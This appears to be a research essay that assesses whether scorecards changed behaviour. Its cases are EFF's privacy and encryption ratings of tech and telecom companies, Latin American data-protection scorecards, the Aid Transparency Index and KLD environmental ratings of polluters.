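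EFF gave its lowest score in 2017, one star, to AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon. These totals poorly reflect how the companies had changed. AT&T also had one star in 2013, but that was for belonging to a coalition, while its 2017 star was for publishing figures, publishing guidelines and requiring warrants. Verizon went from no stars in 2013 to four in 2014, two in 2015 and one in 2017, but most of the decline came from tougher criteria. It still published figures and required warrants, which had helped it earn four stars in 2014.

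In every edition, the big telecom companies had made no promise to notify users about government requests. CREDO Mobile and Sonic had both made one, so a phone or internet provider could do it. EFF concluded that the large companies put government requests ahead of their users' privacy. Six years of poor scores had not changed that, and neither had the Snowden disclosures, even though Verizon was at the centre of them.

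### Latin America and Spain

Scorecards outside the United States started at different times and under different laws, which helps to separate their influence from that of the Snowden disclosures. Local digital-rights groups have rated telecom companies on scorecards modelled on EFF's, usually under the name *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* ("Who defends your data?"). Karisma Foundation's *Where Is My Data?*, a Colombian edition, was part of an EFF-coordinated effort in five countries. The first editions in Colombia, Mexico and Peru came out in 2015. Brazil followed in 2016, Chile and Paraguay in 2017, Argentina and Spain in 2018, Panama in 2019 and Nicaragua in 2020. EFF compared the results across all ten countries in 2023.

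The best evidence of influence comes from Chile. Derechos Digitales published its first edition there in 2017, and the local branch of Claro has published a transparency report since 2018. The earliest global report that EFF could find from Claro's parent, the Mexican company América Móvil, dates from 2021, so the Chilean branch was probably not following instructions from headquarters. Claro's Chilean branch also promised to notify users of data requests in civil, labour and family cases, as did WOM, a smaller competitor.

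After the mass protests of 2019 and the start of the pandemic, Derechos Digitales added criteria on requests for data about many people at once, such as everyone whose phone was near a certain mast. By 2022 Claro, VTR and WOM were reporting on such requests. EFF reported that all three improved their scores that year even though the criteria had become stricter. The protests and the pandemic had also made Chileans more concerned about surveillance, so the scorecard was again not the only pressure on the companies, but their new disclosures closely matched its criteria.

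Claro behaved differently in Colombia. Karisma had been rating providers there since 2015, but in 2023 EFF found neither a local transparency report nor local guidelines from Claro, so a scorecard alone was evidently not enough to make the company publish them. Competition may be one reason for the difference, since EFF observed that in Chile the smaller providers WOM and VTR had tried to outdo the market leaders.

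Telefónica, the Spanish group behind the Movistar and Vivo brands, shows how a parent company's disclosures can look like the result of local scorecards. Its first transparency report covered 17 countries and gave separate figures for those in Latin America, which no telecom company had done before, according to Access Now, an international digital-rights group. Telefónica has published these reports since at least 2016, before Argentina, Chile or Spain had a scorecard. Local raters could therefore credit the company for figures that their scorecards had not prompted. Telefónica's policy on notifying users varied by country, however. In Argentina it left open the possibility of notifying them, and in Chile and Peru it refused.

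National law is the other main rival explanation. EFF attributed the differences between countries partly to the strength of their legal safeguards. In Spain, companies' privacy policies improved noticeably after the European Union's data-protection regulation took effect. But Colombia, Mexico and Peru had data-protection laws in 2015, and companies there still scored badly in the first editions because their policies were missing, incomplete or hard to find. Companies in Panama and Nicaragua also failed to publish comprehensive policies, even though they had laws to follow.

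In Paraguay, privacy policies improved while the country had no comprehensive data-protection law, which makes the EFF-inspired scorecard by the local group TEDIC a more plausible cause there. Paraguay has since adopted such a law, and the scorecard's 2026 edition also assesses companies against it, so any further improvement could be due to either the law or the scorecard.

Some criteria had little or no effect. Since 2020 the Brazilian group InternetLab has asked companies to publish their data-protection impact assessments, which examine the risks of using personal data. By 2023 none had done so. In Argentina, EFF's *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* describes companies that explain better how they process data but still do poorly at disclosing how they handle government demands. The Eticas Foundation rated Spanish providers in 2018, 2020 and 2022, and according to EFF they still fell short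 of robust commitments in the 2022 edition. Across the region, promises to notify users remained perhaps the hardest to obtain, because companies argued that secrecy rules prevented them from doing so. EFF says its partners' reports played a relevant role in the promises that companies did make, which is plausible, but the project is assessing its own work.

### What the reports revealed

By the time transparency reports had become common, the researchers who promoted them were complaining that readers could not compare them. Budish told Harvard Law School that companies used different definitions, categories and time periods. Woolery and colleagues needed eight memos to describe how the 43 companies differed, including in how they classified legal demands, whom they counted as affected and what they meant by complying with a request. If one company reported the number of requests and another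 the number of accounts, a reader could not tell which gave the government more.

EFF's star did little to make transparency reports consistent, because it rewarded companies for publishing useful data without requiring a common format. Two very different reports could earn the same credit. New America argued that the lack of a standard had made the reports less useful and perhaps slowed their adoption. Its Open Technology Institute and the Berkman Center drafted a template for companies.

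The total number of requests also may not show how many people were affected. Millicom, which operates as Tigo in Latin America, counts a request about several people or devices as one. When the Mexican authorities ask AT&T for every number registered on a phone mast during a certain period, the company does not record how many numbers it hands over. EFF warned that both practices could lead to underreporting. Telefónica reports both the number of requests and the number of lines affected, but in some countries it reports fewer lines than requests without explaining how that is possible.

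Millicom also combines its figures for groups of countries, saying that several governments forbid it to publish national ones. EFF was sceptical, because earlier research on the law in Colombia, Panama and Paraguay had found no such ban. Millicom's branch in Colombia publishes national figures detailed enough to be useful. They show, for instance, that the Colombian army made four requests for subscriber data in 2021 and that intelligence agencies made ten. But Millicom's global report says that it must give the authorities in Colombia direct access to its network, and any data they collect that way without asking the company would not appear in a count of requests.

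Transparency reports may still have changed some companies' conduct. Budish told Harvard Law School that the most surprising benefit was internal, in that producing a report made many companies invest in how they handled government requests and improve it. Budish helped write the toolkit and was relaying what companies had told his team, and he gave no figures. But his account means that the work of counting requests could benefit users even when the published totals told them little.

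## 2013 to 2018: scorecards for encryption

The Snowden documents showed that the NSA took some data without asking companies for it, so a company's promise to resist government requests could not fully protect its users. One NSA programme, MUSCULAR, tapped the cables that connected the data centres of companies like Google and Yahoo. EFF therefore began to rate companies' engineering as well as their legal policies. Its "Encrypt the Web" chart of November 2013 showed which of five technical measures each of 18 companies had taken, and several companies adopted more of them within months. A year after the chart, EFF tried to answer the broader question of which messaging tools keep a conversation safe with its Secure Messaging Scorecard. It withdrew this scorecard because it was misleading the people who relied on it.

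### Five technical measures

EFF's five criteria protect data at different points on its route. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a user's browser and a website. With HSTS, the website instructs the browser to use only HTTPS, which stops an attacker on the network from redirecting the user to an unencrypted version of the page. With forward secrecy, a site uses temporary keys, so a thief who later steals its main key cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier. STARTTLS lets two mail servers encrypt the messages they pass to each other, but only if both support it. Otherwise, the mail travels as plain text. The last criterion, encrypting the links between a company's own data centres, was a direct response to MUSCULAR.

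An outsider can test four of these by connecting to a company's servers, but cannot see the links between data centres. For that criterion, EFF relied on published reports and a survey that some companies never answered. The security news site Threatpost reported the first results. Six companies encrypted the links, Microsoft admitted that it did not, and EFF could not tell for the other 11. Dropbox, Google, Sonic.net and SpiderOak earned all five ticks. Amazon, Apple and Tumblr together earned one tick in total, and AT&T, Comcast and Verizon earned none. Kurt Opsahl, an EFF lawyer, told Threatpost that companies might add more encryption if they saw others getting good reports.

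EFF gave a tick for a concrete plan as well as for finished work. That was reasonable, since such changes can take a large company many months, but it meant a company could get a tick before completing them.

### A year of updates

EFF kept a dated log of changes, as it had in 2011. The table combines this log with the status EFF gave each measure in the chart's last version, from November 2014.

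| Company | What EFF's log reported | Still unfinished in the last version |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 20 November 2013: working on data-centre links and STARTTLS | Data-centre links |
| Tumblr | 20 November 2013: HTTPS planned for 2013 and HSTS for 2014 | HTTPS by default, HSTS |
| Microsoft | 5 December 2013: plans for data-centre links and forward secrecy; 16 December: plans for HSTS and STARTTLS | Data-centre links, HSTS |
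| Twitter | 13 March 2014: STARTTLS in place | Nothing |
| Yahoo | 2 April 2014: several improvements | HSTS, and HTTPS outside its mail service |
| WordPress.com | 6 June 2014: HTTPS for every blog by the end of the year | HTTPS for every blog |

By April 2014, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo had joined the four companies with full marks, bringing the total to eight. On an earlier copy of the page, EFF (2013) had revised the count four times, by one company each time. But the last version still marked at least one measure as planned or in progress for six of the eight. Tumblr had first told EFF it would move to HTTPS in 2013, but in March 2014 it offered HTTPS only as an optional setting for logged-in users.

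Microsoft's two announcements are the best sign in the log that the chart influenced a company. The first, on 5 December, covered data-centre links and forward secrecy. Eleven days later Microsoft told EFF that it also planned HSTS and STARTTLS, the two remaining items on EFF's list. Microsoft may have planned all four from the start, but it evidently wanted EFF to know about them. It had finished part of the work by July 2014, when Outlook.com had both STARTTLS and forward secrecy.

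The log has no entry for Amazon, Apple, AT&T, Comcast or Verizon, which had all scored badly. The three telecom companies had also ignored most of what EFF asked for in "Who Has Your Back", so their absence is not surprising. The absence of Amazon and Apple is harder to reconcile with the theory that a low score makes a company act, because both sold services to customers who cared about security.

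### Who encrypted the mail?

In June 2014 EFF wrote that Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and Yahoo had deployed STARTTLS in the months after it started rating them, and that Microsoft was doing so. It said it believed "most or all" of these companies had acted in response to its report. It also cited figures that Google published the same day. EFF averaged those for incoming and outgoing mail and found that the share encrypted in transit between Gmail and other providers had risen from 33 per cent in December 2013 to 58 per cent. A snapshot from Facebook two weeks earlier showed similar results.

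The dates rule out several other explanations for that rise. Google published its figures after the rise had happened. Its decision to favour HTTPS sites in search results came later, in August, and concerned websites rather than mail. CloudFlare, which helps run many websites, began offering free HTTPS in September. Browsers did not start warning users about passwords on unencrypted pages until 2017.

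This leaves the surveillance revelations, which are hard to separate from the scorecard because EFF created it in response to them. They are enough to explain Yahoo's decision, since it ran a large mail service and the NSA had tapped its data-centre links. Twitter is better evidence of EFF's influence. It did not provide email accounts, and the mail in question was its notifications to users, which could include the text of private messages. Concern about surveillance might have led Twitter to encrypt those notifications anyway, but EFF's public scorecard also showed STARTTLS as the only item Twitter lacked for a full score.

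The jump from 33 to 58 per cent is weaker evidence of broad change than it looks, because it counts messages, and one large provider can move the figure a long way by changing a setting. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, analysed more than a year of connections to and from Gmail. Encrypted mail coming into Gmail rose by 82 per cent over a year, according to Vice's *Email Encryption Is Broken*, and the researchers attributed much of this to a few big providers such as Yahoo and Outlook. Most smaller providers still lagged behind, Tom's Hardware reported in *STARTTLS Email Encryption Improperly Configured By Smaller Providers, Say Researchers*.

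This pattern fits EFF's claim and the rival explanation equally well. EFF had rated Yahoo and Microsoft but not the small providers, and the big providers also had more engineers and more to fear from headlines about surveillance. EFF quoted no company that credited the report. The most likely explanation is that the revelations made companies want to encrypt more, and the chart influenced which measures they chose and how soon they announced them.

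### The spread of HTTPS

EFF's influence on the adoption of HTTPS is harder to establish, because more people were promoting it. *The Market's Law of Privacy* (Gupta, 2017) recounts that the protocol dates from 1994, but that for years companies used it mainly for payments and other sensitive transactions. Gupta examined whether a determined minority could impose a security standard on a whole industry. The case studies suggested that a single actor often could, but that this actor was usually a large company in the right position.

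For HTTPS, that company was Google. After it changed its search ranking to favour HTTPS sites in August 2014, it published the HTTPS status of 100 popular sites, and its engineers proposed that browsers mark unencrypted sites as insecure. Gupta reports that the share of pages loaded over HTTPS on Windows computers then rose from 39 per cent in March 2015 to 52 per cent in January 2017. Unlike EFF, Google could send more visitors to sites that used HTTPS and, through its Chrome browser, warn people away from sites that did not.

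But Gupta's figures begin seven months after the ranking change, so they can't show whether the change sped up the spread of HTTPS. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier count in which the number of leading websites with a security certificate, which HTTPS requires, grew by 23 per cent between 2012 and 2013. The trend therefore began before Google's ranking change and largely before EFF's chart. Google also described the ranking effect as "a very lightweight signal".

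Felt and colleagues, who worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, thought that popular sites had adopted HTTPS in response to public demand and to use browser features that work only over HTTPS. They thought that smaller sites had benefited from publishing platforms that now supported HTTPS and from Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates. At the time of Gupta's study, the security firm Symantec charged $1,499 a year for a certificate. EFF was one of the partners that announced Let's Encrypt in November 2014, and EFF probably did more for HTTPS by helping to remove this cost than by rating 18 companies. Its review of that year listed Let's Encrypt alongside Google's ranking change, CloudFlare's offer and Reset the Net, a campaign in which WordPress.com's owner had announced its move to HTTPS.

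Google's list of 100 sites was a scorecard, and Felt and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison with sites that nobody had singled out. Between February 2016 and February 2017, the share of the 100 that offered HTTPS rose from 39 to 54 per cent. In a sample of about a million sites, it rose almost as fast, from 30 to 40 per cent in ten months. The share that sent every visitor to HTTPS automatically rose by 20 points among the 100 and by only five in the larger sample, although it roughly doubled in both. The researchers tested the two groups differently, and the 100 were much bigger sites, so the difference may have nothing to do with Google's list. But the growth in the larger sample shows that HTTPS could spread without naming and shaming.

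Two later tracking sites applied EFF's idea to particular groups of websites. In December 2016 the Freedom of the Press Foundation launched Secure the News, which grades news sites on HTTPS. The US government ran a similar site, Pulse, for its own web addresses. In early 2017 EFF praised the progress in both groups and thought metrics had given the sites in each an incentive to improve.

There is little evidence that Secure the News led news sites to adopt HTTPS. EFF named nine that had recently switched, but four of them, including Wired and the Guardian, did so before Secure the News existed. The other five, including the New York Times, switched in January 2017, soon after it launched. They had probably begun work before anyone graded them, because switching is slow. EFF explained that a newspaper may have decades of archived pages with images and scripts from other sites, and has to secure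 them all.

Government sites had made more progress, with about 70 per cent of federal web addresses supporting HTTPS, compared with 33 per cent of the top million sites. EFF gave much of the credit to a 2015 order from the White House budget office that required federal agencies to adopt HTTPS. Pulse showed which agencies had complied, which may have made the order easier to enforce. These figures cannot show what Pulse would have achieved without the order.

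### The Secure Messaging Scorecard

EFF published its second encryption scorecard on 4 November 2014 with the journalist Julia Angwin of ProPublica and the cryptographer Joseph Bonneau of Princeton. It covered more than three dozen tools for chat, email and calls. Bonneau (2014) wrote in *EFF Secure Messaging Scorecard* that it was meant to be simple enough for users and journalists to draw conclusions from, and to offer "reasonable carrots" to developers who added security features.

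EFF's *Secure Messaging Scorecard* gave each tool up to seven ticks. The first was for encrypting messages in transit. The second was for end-to-end encryption, in which only the users hold the keys, so the provider cannot read the messages. The next two were for a way to verify a contact's identity and for forward secrecy. The last three were for openness to inspection: published source code, a documented design, and an independent security audit within the past year.

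EFF's *Which Messaging Technologies Are Truly Safe and Secure?* (2014) gave all seven ticks to six tools, including TextSecure and Cryptocat, a small browser-based chat program. Apple's iMessage did best among the mass-market products, with five. The consumer site Techlicious reported that WhatsApp and Facebook's chat had two each and BlackBerry Messenger had one.

Security experts objected within hours. Skype had received a tick for end-to-end encryption, although the Snowden documents indicated that the NSA could intercept its calls. Bonneau said EFF had taken developers at their word about their features, and conceded that this was a mistake. EFF removed the tick six days after the launch.

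The audit column was a more lasting problem, because a tick showed only that an audit had taken place. EFF did not judge the audits' quality or require anyone to publish them. Bonneau noted that an audit of the tool Subrosa had not been particularly favourable but still counted because it was recent. The chat program Pidgin also received the tick, although its developers told EFF that they did not know how thorough their audits had been. Cryptocat's perfect score annoyed critics who remembered its history of serious flaws. Peter Eckersley, EFF's technology projects director, replied that audits are meant to find flaws and that the developers had fixed these. O'Neill reported both sides of the argument in *The fight over EFF's Secure Messaging Scorecard*.

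Another complaint was that the scorecard ignored metadata, the record of who contacts whom and when. Intelligence agencies can learn a great deal from metadata without reading the messages. In *EFF Insecure Messaging Scorecard*, posted to a cryptographers' mailing list, von lynX (2014) argued that no tool on the scorecard deserved to be called secure, because none hid metadata. EFF had stated in its criteria that it did not require tools to encrypt metadata. Eckersley, in *EFF begins a Campaign for Secure and Usable Cryptography*, said that metadata protection would come in a later phase, along with tests of how easy the tools were to use. Bonneau told ProPublica that the team was "mostly grading for effort", but a reader looking at a column of green ticks was unlikely to interpret them that way.

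### What developers did

Like Ranking Digital Rights, Bonneau expected a scorecard to work through sympathetic employees. He told the technology site Motherboard that engineers who wanted to add security features could promise their bosses good publicity.

One story from the launch fits this account. Eckersley told O'Neill that at least one "household name" company had pulled a team off another project to audit its messaging product, and that the team had found and fixed many problems. If this is accurate, the scorecard's audit criterion, which experts criticised most, improved a product and not just a policy document. But Eckersley did not name the company, so nobody can check the story, and he had an interest in telling it.

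Other early responses are harder to interpret. Within ten days of the launch, BlackBerry and Viber told EFF about security reviews it had missed, and gained ticks for them. Wickr, a messaging app that had lost several points, told ProPublica that it was testing a way to verify contacts and preparing a paper on its design. It had probably started work on both before the scores came out.

WhatsApp is the most important case because it had the most users. It scored two out of seven on 4 November 2014, and two weeks later it announced that it was introducing end-to-end encryption, using technology from the developers of TextSecure. The work must have begun before EFF published the scorecard, because nobody could have built encryption into such a large service in two weeks. Eckersley had also told Motherboard at the launch that WhatsApp, Google and Yahoo already had serious projects in the works.

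WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption on 5 April 2016, and Viber, which had more than 800 million users, introduced its own 14 days later. Viber said it had been working on this for a long time. Gupta found the timing extraordinary, and suspected that the Snowden revelations were a key reason many developers had added encryption. Competition with WhatsApp may have determined when Viber released its version. These events can be explained without a scorecard, though one may have helped make end-to-end encryption the feature on which apps competed.

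In *What is a Good Secure Messaging Tool?*, Musiani and Ermoshina (2017) looked for the scorecard's influence by interviewing 53 developers, users and security trainers in several countries and, separately, three people at EFF. Developers saw many flaws in the scorecard but still tended to treat EFF as a standard-setter or trendsetter, partly because they knew users would follow what looked like EFF's advice. Some developers advertised their scores on their websites. These findings are good evidence that developers paid attention to the scorecard but weaker evidence that they changed their products, because the interviews dealt more with opinions of the scorecard than with which features a team had added and why.

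### What users understood

EFF's staff gave Musiani and Ermoshina different accounts of whom the scorecard was for. The person who had run it said it was for both users and developers. The coordinator of its planned successor said it was originally a checklist for developers, and that "it backfired" when users treated it as a guide to choosing an app. Trainers in several European countries had used it in their lessons. EFF worried most about people in places such as Syria and Egypt, who could be physically harmed if they trusted the wrong app.

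*Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, by Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues, was the first study to test whether ordinary users could understand the scorecard. Bonneau, who by then had a post at EFF, was a co-author. The researchers interviewed 60 people in Britain, asking them to rank the tools they had used from most to least secure and explain why. Many relied on cues such as call quality, price or whether an app asked for a phone number. The researchers then gave participants a printed copy of the scorecard to compare with their own ranking.

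No participant's ranking matched it. Fifty-seven of the 60 did not know the difference between encryption in transit and end-to-end encryption, which is what separated the first two columns. Almost none understood forward secrecy or contact verification. The last three columns could have had the opposite of their intended effect, because 51 participants believed that a tool is safer if its workings are secret. For them, a tick for published source code was a reason to distrust the tool.

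The participants were mostly students, and the researchers did not test which app people chose after reading the scorecard. Even so, the results undermine the idea that users would choose high-scoring apps and so put pressure on the others. Abu-Salma and colleagues doubted that better wording would help, because people misunderstood what encryption is. They reported that EFF was redesigning the scorecard partly because of their findings.

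### Why the checklist suited one and not the other

Anyone can check whether a mail server accepts encrypted connections by trying to make one. Software can repeat this kind of test across a million sites, as Felt and colleagues did for HTTPS, and a company cannot improve its result by overstating its security. Messaging apps are harder to score because their security depends on the absence of mistakes that nobody has found yet. An audit is the usual way to look for them, but EFF could find no fair measure of how good an audit was. If it gave credit only for published audits, companies would have a reason to hire auditors who found easy problems and ignored deeper ones. If it asked auditors to vouch for the product, companies could look for one who would. Counting the flaws found would not work either, because a low number could mean good code or a bad auditor. For EFF to audit 40 tools itself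 would have taken one person a full year, according to the staff member who ran the scorecard.

Adding up ticks also made more sense for "Encrypt the Web" than for messaging apps. Each of its measures closes a particular gap, so a company with four is better protected than it was with three. Some messaging features matter far more than others. EFF's coordinator gave Musiani and Ermoshina the example of two apps with five ticks each, only one of which has end-to-end encryption. A beginner would think them equally safe, but the company behind the one without it could read every message. A weighted score would not have solved this, because the right weights depend on the user. Someone hiding from a government may need to conceal whom they talk to, while someone who dislikes advertising may be well served by an app their friends already use.

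The two scorecards also relied on the public to different degrees. STARTTLS works without the user's knowledge, so users did not need to understand the column. Gupta found that security measures spread most easily when they run in the background. The Secure Messaging Scorecard needed users to read the table correctly and then persuade their friends to switch apps.

Measurable criteria also have limits. A provider can support STARTTLS and still receive unencrypted mail, because an attacker on the network can interfere with the request to encrypt. Tom's Hardware reported that this happened to 96 per cent of mail sent from Tunisia to Gmail. Even so, a tick for STARTTLS accurately described the provider's server. The stated purpose of "Encrypt the Web" was to make secret tapping harder, so that the government would have to go through the courts. It did not claim that a company with five ticks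 was safe in general.

In August 2016 EFF archived the messaging scorecard and warned people not to rely on it. It planned to replace the ticks with groups of tools, ranked from the best to those nobody should use, and to explain each tool in writing. It planned to leave the top group empty, because no existing app was both easy to use and safe against a hostile government. It also planned to stop accepting developers' private assurances and to credit only their public statements.

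EFF never released the new version. After several internal drafts, it announced in 2018 that it could not describe the security of many popular apps consistently and completely while accounting for the different dangers its readers faced. It wrote that the scorecard format had "dangerously oversimplified" the question. Instead, it published a series of articles on how to think about choosing an app, without recommending any.

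## 2007 to 2019: studies of ratings that had a comparison group

EFF's charts recorded what rated companies did, but nobody tracked similar unrated companies over the same years. Researchers studying ratings of aid donors and industrial polluters have made that comparison, so they can estimate how much of a change the rating caused. The aid study is the closest parallel to the technology scorecards because it examines a small advocacy group that scores much larger organisations on what they disclose.

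### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the gain among unrated bodies from the gain among rated ones. The table uses invented numbers for an example in which an advocacy group starts scoring ten aid agencies in 2010 and leaves out ten others. Researchers measure the openness of all 20 on a scale from 0 to 100.

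| Average openness (invented numbers) | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | Change, 2010 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rated agencies | 34 | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| Ten unrated agencies | 24 | 30 | 41 | +11 |
| Gap between them | 10 | 10 | 17 | +7 |

The rated agencies gained 18 points and the unrated ones gained 11, so the rating's estimated effect is seven points. The rated agencies were more open to begin with, but this does not bias the estimate if both groups would have improved at the same pace without the rating. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the groups improved at the same pace before the rating began. Here both gained six points between 2008 and 2010. If the unrated agencies had gained only two, the rated ones would already have been pulling ahead by four points every two years, and the rating would account for only about three of the seven points.

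If the unrated agencies copied the rated ones, the estimate is too low. For example, if 3 of the unrated agencies' 11 points came from copying, the rating's true effect was 10 points.

The calculation needs a measure of openness that covers unrated bodies and goes back to before the rating began. A scorecard covers only the bodies the scorer chose, and only from when scoring began. This is the main practical reason nobody has done the same calculation for EFF's stars.

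### The Aid Transparency Index

In 2010 an official in Malawi's finance ministry said the government did not really know where foreign aid was going in the country, and so could not plan its own spending on schools and doctors. Weaver (2018) recalls the conversation in *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?* to show how little donors then disclosed. Publish What You Fund, a British advocacy group, has tried to change this with the Aid Transparency Index, which rates and ranks donors such as national aid ministries and US government agencies on the amount and quality of information they publish. In 2017 the group had fewer than ten staff and a budget of about £600,000.

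Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, tested whether the index made the donors it covered more open. They built a panel, a dataset that tracks the same donors each year, for 2006 to 2013. The index's editions date from 2011, so the panel also shows how donors behaved before then. It also lets researchers compare donors inside the index with donors outside it.

Honig and Weaver combined these figures with interviews to find out why donors had changed. Weaver gives the total as 465 open-ended interviews in seven countries with people involved in aid. The published article reports more than 150 interviews with key informants between 2010 and 2017. By comparison, Ranking Digital Rights' evaluator interviewed 12 company representatives.

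Agencies whose main job is to distribute aid, such as the US Agency for International Development, were much more likely to respond to the index than bodies for which aid is a sideline, such as the US Department of Defense. An agency's independence, roughly its freedom to run its own affairs, also affected its response, but only among the aid agencies.

The size of the effect therefore depends on the donor. The published correction to *A Race to the Top?* (2019) gives the coefficients behind one estimate, from a model that takes independence into account. The coefficient is −9.038 for coverage by the index and 37.97 for an interaction term, which measures how the effect of coverage varies with another characteristic of the agency. Honig and Weaver add the two to get a net effect of about 29 points on their measure of transparency.

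The sum applies to an agency that has one full unit of the characteristic, so a typical donor should not expect a gain of that size. The same formula gives a gain of about ten points for an agency with half a unit and a fall of nine points for an agency with none. A single average for all donors would hide this variation, just as the average number of EFF stars hid the difference between Twitter and Verizon.

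The interviews suggest that the index worked through senior staff who could champion openness and move resources towards better reporting. According to Weaver, these people worried about their standing among other aid professionals and did not expect a good score to bring their agency money. Agency staff also learned what good reporting looked like through regular contact with Publish What You Fund, and over time they came to treat the index's standards as their own. Pressure from politicians mattered less, though reformers on bodies such as appropriations committees, which control agencies' budgets, could cite the index's clear standards.

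Of these studies, the aid study best supports the technology scorers' own theory, which is that scores help employees who already want better practices. Ranking Digital Rights and Joseph Bonneau both expected this, but their only evidence was what a few companies had told them. In the aid study, people inside the organisations described this process, and the panel data fit their accounts, since the agencies with the most aid professionals responded most.

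The comparison still has weaknesses. Publish What You Fund chose which donors to rate, and it may have chosen those already under the most pressure to open up. A 2011 summit on aid effectiveness in Busan, South Korea, also raised hopes for transparency. The method removes the summit's effect if it influenced covered and uncovered donors equally, but if it mainly influenced the large Western donors that the index covered, some of its effect would be mistaken for the index's. Weaver has also become less of an outsider since the study. By 2020 she had worked on the index as an external reviewer, and both of her summaries of the research appeared on Publish What You Fund's website.

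*The promise* (Weaver, 2020) reports that interviewees praised the index for getting donors to report on time but criticised its criteria. Some said that the systems they had built to satisfy it were not the most efficient way for their organisation to be open, and that the pressure to conform had deterred designs that would have suited them better. The index's 2020 edition had 35 indicators, and a donor with an unusual way of working had to fit them all or lose points.

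### Few people used the data

Publish What You Fund wanted donors to disclose more so that governments and citizens in poorer countries could see where aid went and demand that it be better used. In *Evaluating aid transparency*, Glennie, Culver and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence that they did. The researchers worked for the consultancy Oxford Policy Management. The Hewlett Foundation, which funds aid transparency projects, wanted their findings to guide its grants. They interviewed officials, donors and campaigners around the world and studied Ghana and Tanzania more closely. The evaluation reports 57 interviews in its text but 48 in its table.

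Donors had become far more open about how much they spent and where. Most now published in the common format for aid data set by the International Aid Transparency Initiative, which the index is linked to. In the index's 2020 edition, 26 of 47 donors were in its top two categories, "good" and "very good". But people in the recipient countries hardly used the data. Glennie and colleagues contacted civil society groups that seemed likely to need it and found none that used data from the initiative. They had planned to trace what happened after people used the data, but dropped the plan because they found so little use.

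Part of the problem was the data, which were often not detailed enough to follow spending in a particular district, sometimes contradicted the figures from a donor's own local office, and seldom showed what a project had achieved. Few potential users knew the database existed, and those who did needed technical skill to search it. Even donors in the index's top ten did not consistently tell people in recipient countries about the data, and donor staff tended to think of the public back home as their main audience. The donors themselves got some use from having their figures in a standard form.

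Glennie and colleagues conclude that agencies do enough to "tick the box" on transparency. This is close to paper compliance, but the donors did publish the figures, which is the conduct that the index rates. They met the criterion in full, but the benefit that had justified it mostly did not appear. Two countries cannot represent every recipient of aid, and some interviewees thought it unfair to expect results so soon. But Weaver also named this gap between publication and benefit as the index's main unresolved problem, because the index measures the supply of data and not its use.

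Together, the two studies show that a scorecard can make organisations disclose more even if nobody outside reads what they disclose. The senior staff whom Honig and Weaver interviewed cared what their peers thought of the score, which those peers could see without opening the database. Transparency reports could have spread among internet companies in the same way, which would explain why they became common while researchers were still complaining that nobody could compare them.

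### Toxic emissions after a bad rating

Researchers can test the effect of ratings more strictly with industrial companies, because they can measure what the companies did as well as what they published. KLD Research & Analytics, a US firm, began rating companies in the early 1990s for investors who wanted to avoid socially harmful businesses. It credited companies with environmental "strengths", such as recycling, and marked them down for "concerns", such as hazardous waste. KLD extended its ratings to an index of the 1,000 largest US public companies in 2001, and to the next 2,000 in 2003.

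This expansion came close to an experiment because KLD chose the new companies by size, regardless of how much they polluted, and companies could not opt in or out. Researchers could look up each company's emissions in the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government register. The law requires factories in certain industries to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release, whether or not anyone has rated their owner.

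In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected companies with poor ratings to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. A poor rating meant that a company had at least one concern and no strengths. They found that newly rated companies with poor ratings tended to cut their emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies did.

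Many of the possible emissions cuts cost little. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) gives examples from the government register. One electrical equipment firm reduced its copper emissions by cutting wire more accurately. A chemicals firm sent its shift supervisors to look for leaks every four hours. A manager who wanted a better rating could order changes like these within the year and might save money.

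One limit on these findings is the accuracy of the ratings. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's "concern" ratings summarised past environmental performance fairly well, but that its "strength" ratings did not accurately predict how much a company would pollute. A company with a poor rating therefore usually had something to fix, but a good rating was much less informative, and investors who relied on it could reward the wrong firms.

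Researchers also disagree about what a good rating does. In Sharkey and Bromley's data, companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings cut their emissions, relative to unrated companies, at least as much as poorly rated companies did. Most of the first group had neutral ratings, so this is weak evidence about the effect of good ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) reports a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which companies that received favourable ratings later performed worse. If that is right, a scorecard that gives many full scores may reduce the pressure on the companies at the top. EFF avoided this, perhaps without intending to, by making its criteria harder once many companies had met them.

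### The influence of rated peers

Sharkey and Bromley used the same expansion to ask whether a company responds to the rating of its competitors. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and counted companies as peers if they described their products in similar words in the filings that regulators require of public companies. They then compared each company with itself over time, as KLD rated more of its peers, and adjusted for the general decline in emissions and for changes such as the opening or closing of factories.

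On average, each percentage-point increase in the share of a company's peers that were rated was associated with about 6.6 per cent lower emissions. The reduction came almost entirely from companies that were rated themselves. Unrated companies as a whole did not respond, but those in highly regulated industries, such as mining, chemicals and paper, did. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that these companies may have copied their rated peers or expected KLD to rate them next.

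Poorly rated companies in highly regulated or highly competitive industries cut emissions as KLD rated more of their peers. In other industries, the number of rated peers made no clear difference to poorly rated companies. Companies with better ratings responded to their peers' ratings in every setting. The companies a campaigner would most want to reach thus most needed some pressure besides the rating.

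The direction of these results is more believable than their size. In highly regulated industries, the model implies that rating another ten per cent of a poorly rated company's peers would cut that company's emissions by about 95 per cent, which is too large an effect to take literally. Only about 70 of the 854 yearly observations concern a poorly rated company, so a few large changes could have strongly affected the results. Sharkey and Bromley call their findings on regulation and competition preliminary because companies were not randomly assigned to these settings.

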